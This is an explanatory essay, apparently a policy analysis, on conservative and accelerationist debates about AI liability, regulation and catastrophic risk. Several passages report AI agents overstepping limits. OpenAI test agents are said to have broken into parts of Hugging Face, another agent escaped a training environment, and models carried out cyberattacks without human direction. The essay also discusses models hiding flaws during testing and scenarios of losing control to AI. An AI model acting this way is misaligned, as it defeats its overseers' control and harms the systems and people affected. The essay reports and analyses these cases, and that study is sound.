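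He has a point about the companies, since one that thinks its next model could be catastrophic is free not to train it. People outside the right are also suspicious of the antitrust request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, in the liberal *Washington Monthly*.

A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is why Amodei wants coordination. When Sacks tells the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence, he is recommending a deal between competitors, which antitrust law restricts. Good intentions may not protect them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and said it was protecting public safety. The companies may still not need a full exemption from antitrust law, because the Justice Department can tell them in advance whether it would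 challenge a particular plan.

### Where liability works and where it fails

The economic case for liability is that the price of an AI model does not reflect the harm it may do to people who had no part in the sale. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), argues that courts could make developers pay for this harm. Developers would then have a reason to prevent it, and no official would need to know in advance which precautions work best. This should appeal to anyone who shares the accelerationists' doubts about central planning.

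Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, a figure invented for this example. One of its models might delete hospital records, and another might enable a global cyberattack.

| | Deleted hospital records | Global cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if it happens | $500 million | $400 billion |
| Cost of a safeguard | $20 million | $200 million |
| The safeguard cuts the yearly chance | from 10% to 2% | from 1% to 0.5% |
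| Expected damage avoided | $40 million | $2 billion |
| Expected saving for the developer | $40 million | $50 million |

With the hospital records, the developer would have to pay for all the damage, so it would buy the safeguard, spending $20 million to save $40 million. If nobody could sue, the safeguard would save the developer nothing, and it probably wouldn't buy it.

The safeguard against the cyberattack is a much better bargain for society, because it costs $200 million and avoids $2 billion in expected damage. But the developer cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has, so the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by only half a percent of that, or $50 million, and it does not buy it. It would need at least $40 billion in assets for the threat of a lawsuit to make the safeguard worth buying. The largest AI companies are worth more than that, so liability might still influence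 them. A start-up worth $1 billion would save only $5 million. Liability therefore puts the least pressure on "Little Tech", which may be part of its appeal to investors, but a small company could still build something dangerous. Lawsuits would also be impossible if AI killed everyone.

Lawsuits have other limits. A court may blame the criminal who misused a model rather than its developer. American law on software is unsettled. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that no general law protects software from liability, and mentions Apple's payments over its battery software and a Snapchat filter that showed users' speed and led to fatal car crashes. The 2021 appeal in the Snapchat case decided that the parents could sue, not that the company was at fault. Most American product liability is state law, so a broad federal preemption of state AI rules could weaken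 the discipline that Sacks relies on unless Congress exempted ordinary lawsuits.

Europe is about to test one version of this. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to prove that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless. European lawmakers also have an AI Act and did not treat strict liability as a substitute for regulation.

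To cover the larger disasters, Weil has suggested that courts could award extra damages after a small accident that might easily have been a catastrophe, and that the law could require developers to carry insurance. Both would help, but requiring insurance before a model's release would bring back the licensing Sacks wants to avoid, because a company would need a private insurer's permission to release it.

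### Replies from safety advocates and conservatives

Safety advocates mostly support liability but think it is not enough. Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it made sense for developers to carry some liability, but that this would not remove the incentive to race to superintelligence (openparliament.ca). Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, testified that liability should deal with current harms, and that developers do not fully know how to control the systems they build (openparliament.ca). If he is right, the threat of a lawsuit can make developers slow down or spend more on research, but it can't provide safeguards that don't exist yet.

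Karpf (2026) raises a related objection to voluntary monitoring in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei compares METR's evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection applies to Sacks's preference for self-restraint at least as much as to Amodei's plan.

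Too much liability could be worse for accelerationists than a modest set of rules. Mowshowitz, who wants strong safety rules, warns in *AI #138 Part 2* that chatbots probably could not survive if users could sue whenever a chatbot's advice turned out badly. "Product liability" can mean anything from a narrow duty to fix known dangers to a standard that broad, and Sacks has not said publicly in any detail where he would draw the line.

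Conservatives disagree about AI regulation. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review on 1 December, that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside his own company. But some Republicans want more than lawsuits. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored a bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin that would let people sue over harmful AI systems as defective products. That same month he introduced another with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them.

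## Which of them think AI could be catastrophic, and what do they conclude?

Some of the people who want AI built quickly also think it could be catastrophic. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 percent, and Nick Land expects machines to replace people and welcomes it. Marc Andreessen, by contrast, calls the fear of killer AI a mistake. The table orders six positions roughly from denial of the danger to acceptance of human extinction. Each position is dated because several of these people have changed their minds.

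| Who and when | View of the danger | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, June 2023 | AI has no goals of its own and will not kill us | Build it as fast as possible |
| Peter Thiel, June 2025 | Real, but a global tyranny is at least as frightening | Keep building and resist global controls |
| Dean Ball, October 2026 | AI incidents will get worse | Keep building, but prepare institutions for it |
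| Greg Brockman, November 2026 | Superintelligence could end human control | Keep building, within agreed limits |
| Elon Musk, August 2026 | AI will inevitably escape human control | Build it before anyone else does |
| Nick Land, since the 1990s | Machines will replace humans | Welcome it |

Andreessen's denial is hard to test because he thinks the fear rests on a confusion about what AI is. David Sacks gave a more testable reason in August 2025, when he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" because AI had not rapidly improved itself into a godlike intelligence. He said several companies' models were about equally good and still needed people to direct them and check their work. That was a fair description at the time. But by September 2026 Dario Amodei was calling for a slowdown, partly because AI might soon improve itself faster than companies could control it. *Sam Altman,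 Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei also cited cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had carried out together without human direction. Sacks's reason had become weaker, but he was still calling the fear a panic.

### Thiel and the Singularity Institute

In the 2000s Thiel was a leading funder of the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave it more than $1 million over the years and spoke at its conferences. At the time, the institute hoped to design a superintelligence that would be friendly to people. Thiel met the founders of DeepMind through this circle, and his venture capital firm became one of their first investors.

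By 2022, Yudkowsky had come to think that nobody was likely to make superintelligence safe in time, and in 2023 he called for an international ban on training large models. Thiel moved in the opposite direction. In a January 2023 speech at the Oxford Union, he used Yudkowsky's despair as an example of how people who once looked forward to the future had come to dread it. In November 2023, Thiel warned Sam Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of OpenAI's staff, according to the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

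Thiel still does not deny the danger. He told Ross Douthat in June 2025 that anyone who talks about existential risks should count a totalitarian world state among them, a fear he later developed in his lectures on the Antichrist. When Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. He eventually said yes and went on to talk about transforming human beings rather than replacing them, so the hesitation, though it became notorious, is weak evidence that he would accept extinction.

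The biggest change between Thiel's earlier and later positions was in the proposed remedy for AI's dangers, which went from a research project to a global ban. Someone who hates stagnation and world government could fund the research and then oppose the ban without revising his estimate of the danger. Thiel has not published an estimate, so it is impossible to tell whether he revised it. Money does not explain his change of mind very well, because he was already investing in AI while he funded the institute. New evidence about AI does not explain it either, since the technology's rapid progress should have made him more worried.

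### What Dean Ball came to accept

Ball has left a much clearer record because he writes a newsletter. In February 2024 he attacked SB 1047, a Californian bill, under the title "California's Effort to Strangle AI". The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have been legally liable for some catastrophic harms. Ball thought the state should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. He also argued that open-source developers could not guarantee how strangers would use their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

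Weeks later Ball wrote an article in *Time* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about catastrophe than he is. They wanted AI companies to disclose dangerous abilities found in unreleased models, and to publish the goals they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking a model is safe. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers. In April 2025 Ball proposed that government-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits.

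Dean Ball joined the White House that month and co-wrote the AI Action Plan there (FAI, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026). The plan was mainly about beating China, but it also called for research on controlling AI and for federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. After leaving the government in August, he gave a fairly favorable review of SB 53, California's narrower replacement for SB 1047, and praised its drafters' restraint.

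Ball started at OpenAI on 6 July 2026. He listed "catastrophic risk" first among his new team's subjects in his announcement, quoted in Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026). In October, he told a Harvard audience that he expected AI incidents to "worsen in severity, scale, and speed", and that governments would build much of AI governance in the middle of a crisis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, points to serious flaws that AI systems had just found in the internet's core infrastructure and predicts that another dangerous ability will soon follow and cause its own emergency.

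He is still optimistic about how people will fare. He argues that anyone who had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he concedes that if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to be abandoned.

Ball came to support transparency about 20 months before OpenAI announced that it was hiring him, so his job there cannot explain the change. Nor did the change require much new evidence, since someone who is unsure how dangerous AI is can favour disclosure as an easy way to find out. His growing concern about severe harm, however, follows new evidence. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and then OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help amateurs make biological weapons.

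His statements since July 2026 are harder to interpret because of his move to OpenAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government, and his published lecture carries a note that the views are his own. But OpenAI was recruiting "for the rules as hard as for the research", according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026). A company about to sell shares to the public benefits from having a respected figure who takes the danger seriously and still wants AI built.

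### Greg Brockman, a borderline case

Brockman is OpenAI's president and not a theorist of the right, but he has funded the right's side of this dispute. He and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. He and a16z were also the main early funders of Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political network, which advocates light national rules in place of stricter state ones.

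Yet he has never dismissed the danger. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that fear of AGI slipping out of human control was one reason for founding it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as once saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In May 2023 he, Altman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems, and suggested that developers could agree to limit the yearly rate of progress. The Decoder noted that they still defended building superintelligence.

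A year later, Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that experience would have to guide the company, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

On 30 November 2026 Brockman and Altman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to prevent humanity from losing control. Companies could raise a limit as safety methods improved, and would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing it.

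Brockman and Altman suggest measuring a model's ability by *perplexity*, which depends on how well it predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower number. The measure is imperfect because later training can make a model much better at tasks without improving its perplexity. The proposal also has larger gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules.

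Brockman had suggested something similar in 2023, so the proposal was a smaller change of position than it looked. Two incidents in 2026 had since added evidence for it. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, The Harvard Crimson reports. In September, another agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". That disadvantage also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want limits that bind its rivals.

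A jointly signed text is also weak evidence of what Brockman himself believes. Altman said in November that he and Brockman disagreed about the risks and about how to prevent a loss of control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### Musk's changing remedies

Musk warned about the dangers of AI before most of the industry took them seriously. He compared building it to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and helped found OpenAI the next year because he did not trust Google with the technology. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI will end humanity at about 10 or 20 percent.

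In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier, so a pause would have given it time to catch up. But in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that would have bound xAI as well. His support is the best evidence that his concern is sincere, although OpenAI, which he was suing, opposed the bill.

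By the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk sounded resigned. He thought AI would probably turn out well, but said that even if it didn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

In May 2026 Trump called off an order that would have set up voluntary federal tests of frontier models. The *Washington Post* reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded him, and Semafor gave a similar account. Both relied on unnamed sources. Musk called the claim false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. There is not enough public evidence to tell who is right.

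That August SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. At a meeting with Cursor's staff, Musk reportedly said that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, and Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, both summarise the same report of the meeting in The Information. Pearl adds that Musk said xAI had "fallen behind".

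Less than a month later, Musk answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). But by November he was making fun of Anthropic's fears. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). The payments could total $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

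Musk's stated fear has changed little in twelve years, but his proposed remedies have changed repeatedly. Apart from his support for SB 1047, each one suited his company at the time, which is suspicious. But his interests now conflict, because his own AI business is behind and would gain if the leaders slowed down, while his business renting computers to those leaders gains if they keep growing. Almost any position he took would benefit one of his businesses, so it is very hard to infer his motives from his statements.

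### "Better us than someone less careful"

Altman made the usual argument for building something dangerous in an email to Musk in May 2015. He thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. The argument makes four assumptions:

1. Someone will build dangerous AI whatever we do.
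2. Whoever builds it first can affect how dangerous it is.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. Our joining the race will not make everyone else much more reckless.

A made-up example shows how much the fourth assumption matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if an existing company wins and 10 percent if a more careful newcomer wins, and the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning. If the other companies don't change their behavior, the newcomer lowers the overall risk from 20 to 17.5 percent. But if the extra competition makes every company hurry, and this adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is 20.5 percent, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

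The first assumption is usually true of a single company, which cannot stop the others by giving up. It is less true of all the leading companies together. When Amodei, Altman and Musk all said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, their companies were a large part of the "someone" who would otherwise build it. Getting Google, Meta and the Chinese companies to agree as well is a real coordination problem, but it doesn't prove that nobody can stop.

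People too easily believe the third assumption about themselves. Musk and Altman did not trust Google, so they started OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust its direction and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 because he trusted none of them. The argument helped produce three more competitors, and they cannot all be the most careful. xAI's claim to be the most careful is particularly weak because it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its rivals normally publish, and issued one only the following month.

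In the version of the argument he reportedly gave Cursor's staff, Musk drops the second assumption. Landymore objects that if AI is certain to escape control, it doesn't matter who builds it first. A more charitable reading of Musk is that the first builder could give AI good values before it escapes. He has said since 2023 that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would keep humans around because they are interesting. But biologists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments. xAI also hasn't shown that it can reliably choose a model's values, since Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025.

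OpenAI has had another reason to move quickly. Axios reports that Altman and his colleagues decided to give many people access to AI early, so that the public could get used to it and expose its flaws. This works for flaws that people can notice and repair, but it offers much less protection against a model that hides its flaws during testing, or one whose first serious failure is too large to recover from.

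### Land and the end of humanity

Land needs none of these arguments, because he does not regard human survival as the goal. In "Meltdown" (1994), he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He defended his position more fully in a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality".

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to something worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Land disagrees. He thinks a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that works toward anything else, so the winners will pursue intelligence for its own sake. He considers that a higher purpose than any human one. By that standard, holding AI back to protect people would sacrifice the more important goal.

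The competitive argument fails because a machine that wanted paperclips would also have a reason to improve itself first, since a smarter machine could make more of them later. It could put as much effort into self-improvement as Land's ideal mind, win the competition, and then make paperclips. Even if Land is right about which minds win, that would not make their victory good, any more than the "will of the universe" makes growth good.

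Hardly any of the politically powerful accelerationists say they want humans to lose control to AI, as Land does, but similar ideas may be spreading in the industry. Altman said in November 2026 that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or even advocate handing control to AI, EconoTimes reports. Ball had earlier described a milder view at Harvard, a "silent consensus" among people who think machines will inevitably take over from humans but do not think this is good. Evidence that people can keep control might change their minds, but it would not change Land's, because he does not want people to keep it.

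## Why do traditionalist and populist conservatives object?

Many conservatives would oppose the accelerationists' plans even if they were certain that people could control AI. Traditionalist conservatives, who put religion, family and inherited ways of life first, fear that AI will remove the limits that shape human life. MAGA populists, the nationalist supporters of Donald Trump who distrust large companies and elites, fear that it will take work and power away from ordinary people. Many people belong to both groups, and Senator Josh Hawley can make both complaints in one speech. But the complaints have different premises, and a modest law could resolve some much more easily than others.

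### Whose "constrained vision"?

In *A Conflict of Visions* (1987), the economist Thomas Sowell traced many political disputes to two ideas of human nature. In the "constrained vision", people are selfish and know little, and no reform will do much to change them. A good society relies on institutions that work with flawed people, such as markets, laws and customs, and accepts that every improvement involves a trade-off. In the "unconstrained vision", people can become far better than they are, problems have solutions, and the wisest should lead everyone else to them. One of Sowell's examples of the constrained vision is Adam Smith, who wrote that a man about to lose his little finger would lie awake all night, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Smith asked what would make selfish people behave well, rather than trying to cure their selfishness.

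In his June 2026 essay for The New Atlantis, John Ehrett gives Sowell's term a wider meaning. He describes human beings as limited by their bodies and their mortality, and by the family, place and traditions they grow up in. In his view, people learn from these limits what technology is for. American conservatives could admire the railways and the Moon landing because they believed that law and custom could direct an invention towards decent ends, so that a plane, for example, would be used to dust crops rather than to spy on people.

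Ehrett thinks AI ended this truce because it weakens the limits. People have good reason to ask an elder for advice, or to practise a craft for years, when knowledge is scarce and skill is slow to acquire. A machine that supplies both on demand removes much of that reason. Silicon Valley's previous enthusiasms, the metaverse and the blockchain, raised the same conflict but faded before anyone had to resolve it. Ehrett argues that the two views of the person could no longer coexist with AI, so the alliance between technologists and traditionalists was bound to collapse.

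"Inevitable" is too strong. Much of Ehrett's evidence is that the technology industry got most of what it wanted from the administration while social conservatives got little. An alliance can fail for that reason even when the partners' philosophies are compatible.

Andreessen also says in his manifesto that he holds the constrained vision, by which he means taking people as they are and letting them choose for themselves. His claim is good on economics, because Sowell counted Friedrich Hayek among the constrained thinkers and Andreessen's case against central planning is Hayek's. Sowell's definition does not rule out material progress either, and Ehrett's emphasis on bodies, families and places owes more to traditionalist thought than to Sowell.

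On AI, however, the traditionalists have the stronger claim to Sowell's constrained vision. Sowell's constrained thinkers expect trade-offs, whereas Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem. He also expects machine intelligence to lift the limit on human knowledge that the constrained vision starts from. A consistent follower of Sowell would expect even a wonderful technology to have serious drawbacks, but would also doubt that Congress knows how to direct AI towards humane ends, which is a problem for Ehrett.

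### A false god

Many religious Christians see AI as a "false god", according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Treating AI as a god would be idolatry, which means giving something people have made the trust and worship due to God. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that building AI was among "the most blasphemous endeavors", because its makers want to create something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God". The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* describes the pursuit of AGI as a new religion that promises "digital resurrection".

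The charge fits developers who talk about "building God", as some do. It does not fit a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

A related objection starts from the belief that God made people in his image. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals think nothing should supersede human beings, and that the dispute on the right is really about "man's place in the cosmos". But the same belief could reassure a Christian, because if people get their worth from God, a cleverer machine can't take it away, just as stronger machines did not. The danger would then be that employers and governments stop respecting that worth.

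Catholic teaching on work has long addressed that danger. Pope Leo XIV chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, who defended both workers' rights and private property in an 1891 encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. In 2025 the new pope said that AI posed "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor". His own encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, warns of the dangers of AI and of technology more generally. The American Conservative reported in August 2026 that it had been well received by AI sceptics on the right, many of whom draw on Christian social thought. The encyclical gives them an authority that nobody can easily dismiss as a front for the left, although evangelical Protestants have no duty to follow a pope.

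Not all religious conservatives want to slow AI development. In May 2025 a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted to see AI "accelerating responsibly". One of them, Jeff Grenell, trains pastors and lets them use AI to outline sermons but not to write them. The New Atlantis' *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?* even finds a duty to invent in Genesis. It draws on Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik, who noticed that Genesis describes the creation of Adam twice. In one account God tells Adam to master the world, and in the other he forms Adam from dust and calls him into a covenant. Soloveitchik thought people needed both sides of Adam's nature. The essay therefore proposes better building materials and local control over internet infrastructure rather than a retreat to farming.

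### Work, children and neighbours

Hawley made the fullest populist case in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, an annual meeting of nationalist and religious conservatives. Earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, monopoly and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reported that Sam Altman and other technology executives were praising Trump in person down the street on the day Hawley spoke.

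In the speech, Hawley retold the epic of Gilgamesh, a king who searches for a plant that restores youth and loses it to a snake. He compared the king to technologists who want to overcome death, and said that "we are creatures, not deities". He then made four demands:

- Americans should have a right to meaningful work, and some jobs should be for humans only, including driving, signing contracts and advising on critical medical treatment.
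- People should own the data they create and be able to sue companies that use it.
- Companies should report every time they replace a worker with a machine, the government should inspect frontier models, and chatbots should have strict safety standards for children.
- Congress should not stop the states from regulating AI.

The ban on driverless vehicles would lead to avoidable deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Gregory Conti, who opposes AI more thoroughly than Hawley does, accepts that self-driving cars are already far safer than human drivers. Hawley predicted that self-driving vehicles would put all drivers out of work "near instantly", but robotaxis have so far spread one city at a time.

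Ehrett's broader argument about work is stronger. He describes a Silicon Valley investor who promised that AI would produce a flood of small businesses. When Ehrett later asked what kind, the investor said he meant AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett argues that even if new jobs eventually appear, a single mother who loses her call-centre job has to feed her children now. He adds that a government cheque wouldn't replace the purpose people find in work. Andreessen agrees about the cheque but doesn't believe anyone will need one.

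Hawley drew his evidence for mass unemployment largely from people he distrusts, including one chief executive who forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that companies make AI sound revolutionary because they need to raise trillions of dollars. If McNamee is right about their motives, critics should discount the companies' frightening forecasts as well as their optimistic ones.

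Some conservatives object that existing chatbots already endanger children. Hawley pointed to internal Meta documents that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, are suing OpenAI, and his father told senators that its chatbot had encouraged him. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, wants light regulation so that her state keeps attracting AI companies. She still opposed the plan to block state AI laws because it would have undone protections Texas had just passed for children, and she does not want companies to "beta-test on our kids".

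Data centres have made the dispute local, because they use a lot of electricity, many people find them ugly, and most of the profit goes elsewhere. Joe Allen calls them "a constant humming reminder" of a future that people living nearby don't believe in. But some residents may object to the noise and have no opinion about superintelligence.

### "Technofeudalism"

Bannon uses "technofeudalism" for a society in which a few technology owners have the kind of power over everyone else that feudal lords had over peasants, who worked land the lords controlled and owed them part of what they produced. (The left-wing economist Yanis Varoufakis used the same word as a book title in 2023.) Hawley similarly complains that every innovation of the past twenty years moved power "from us to them".

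Conti writes in Compact that governments need citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, which gives citizens bargaining power. Rulers who can live off oil need their people less, and their countries often fail to become democratic, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. Conti argues that AI could have the same effect everywhere, because governments would have much less reason to grant anyone rights if machines did the work and robots did the fighting.

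This is the most serious of the populist arguments, and it would apply even if the machines were perfectly safe. But countries can avoid the resource curse. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its voters kept control of the money. A country that prepared early might do the same with AI, although Norway still needed its citizens' labour.

The remedies are awkward for people who distrust Washington. Bannon supports partial nationalisation of AI companies and wants powerful models to require government approval. Either policy would shift power from executives to federal officials. Voters can remove a president more easily than Mark Zuckerberg, which is a good reason to prefer officials, but a government that owned the AI systems would depend on its citizens as little as the companies do.

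### From a conference to a campaign

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, went further than Hawley at the same conference, in a speech he later published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). He put the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction at well over 50 percent, but spent most of the talk on what would happen if people survived superintelligence. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of the tutors' makers. Nobody would have a job, so husbands would stop being breadwinners, and artificial lovers would spoil people for marriage. Believers in a "sand-god" of silicon would replace religion with a cult. He called for a worldwide halt and wanted society to treat the developers as "traitors to our nation".

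Miller also responded to the argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China does. He compared the two countries to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should both stop as soon as they see it. The comparison holds if both governments are convinced that nobody can control a superintelligence, but a government that thought it could control one would be tempted to keep building while the other stopped.

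A few hours after his talk, Miller took the microphone and confronted Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who had just compared technology founders to America's Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatism and was largely "globalist, secular, liberal". Sankar was an odd target, since Palantir's leaders want technology companies to serve the nation. But the audience sided with Miller, and applauded when Bannon closed the conference by warning about people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans.

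Miller's approach also worried possible allies. Kaj Sotala, replying on LessWrong, pointed out that Miller's list of enemies of religion included the rationalists, who have done much of the work on AI safety. Miller answered that technical research would not slow anything down, and that moral stigma was the main power opponents had.

By 2026 the opposition had an organisation, Humans First, chaired by Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement. In May more than 60 Trump allies signed its letter urging him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They compared such models to nuclear materials and aircraft, the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reported. Around three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government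 testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, though most coverage led with Bannon. Trump instead signed an order on 2 June that made testing voluntary, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported.

The Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), asked whether Kremer was the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had started. The two sides are publicly connected. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists a signatory from the Future of Life Institute, a long-standing AI safety group. But a shared letter does not show who controls whom, and Hawley and Bannon were attacking the industry well before it appeared. The demand for government approval does come more from the safety movement than from traditionalist thought, and approval would not settle concerns about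 work, since a model that passed every safety test could still take someone's job.

On 9 September 2026 Joe Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, the investor and Palantir co-founder, in Dallas, shortly before Trump spoke at a Republican convention across town. Allen called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" that come to take American jobs, and said that they had "already broken out", a reference to the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face. Lonsdale said that the opposition to AI and surveillance was partly a "psyop from the left", although Allen is an ally of Steve Bannon. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reported that Allen won. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* agreed, but Gizmodo judged only by the applause and had no reporter in the room.

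Miller had used a version of Allen's comparison a year earlier, when he asked conservatives to defend their "digital borders". The comparison is a poor argument, though it may win over audiences that already fear immigration. Allen told the audience that people reject a data centre, as they would a mosque, because those inside "aren't like me". That appeals to hostility towards Muslims and gives people who don't share it no reason to worry about AI. The comparison also blurs who is responsible, because immigrants decide to come themselves, while companies decide to build and release a model.

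### Attempts at an alliance

Some conservatives have tried to keep the two sides together. In a Washington speech in February 2025, Katherine Boyle, a partner at a16z, proposed a "tech–family alliance". She argued that technology could help parents work from home, make education cheaper and give every child a patient AI tutor. This would appeal to families that distrust their local school. But Ehrett notes that Boyle treats the state as the main threat to families, and her plan does little for parents who worry about chatbots.

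R. R. Reno, the editor of the religious magazine First Things, proposed a broader alliance in *A New Fusionism*. He thinks social conservatives and right-wing progressives agree on the "authority of reality", meaning that some things really are better than others and no theory of social justice can change that. He also acknowledges the strain between the two groups. He considers Heliospect, a company that screens embryos for traits such as intelligence, immoral because it destroys human beings and separates sex from reproduction. A critic on the left objected for nearly the opposite reason, that the company encourages people to think of some genes as superior. Reno feels closer to the technologists than to this critic because they at least admit that people differ, but that agreement does not settle whether an embryo is a person.

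In the early 1960s, Frank Meyer argued that American libertarians and traditionalists needed each other, a position known as "fusionism". Corbin Barthold applies the idea to AI in City Journal. He writes that technologists should accept that populists supply the votes and should be open to reasonable rules, while populists should remember that ordinary conservative families want a house, a car and rising wages. He would like technologists to moderate the populists on tariffs and skilled immigration, and populists to push the industry towards parental controls and products that owners can repair.

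Barthold admits that Meyer's alliance held together mainly because both sides feared communism. He hopes that fear of "woke progressivism" will have the same effect. But the Soviet threat lasted for decades, whereas Democrats had already lost the White House when Barthold wrote. On AI, many populists now agree more readily with Bernie Sanders than with David Sacks.

Meyer also argued that virtue has to be freely chosen, so traditionalists should want a free society. AI makes this argument harder to apply. Conti points out that nobody passed a law requiring smartphones, yet many Americans now can't hold a job or attend a university without one. If AI spreads the same way, a family that wants to live without it may not be able to, whatever its legal rights.

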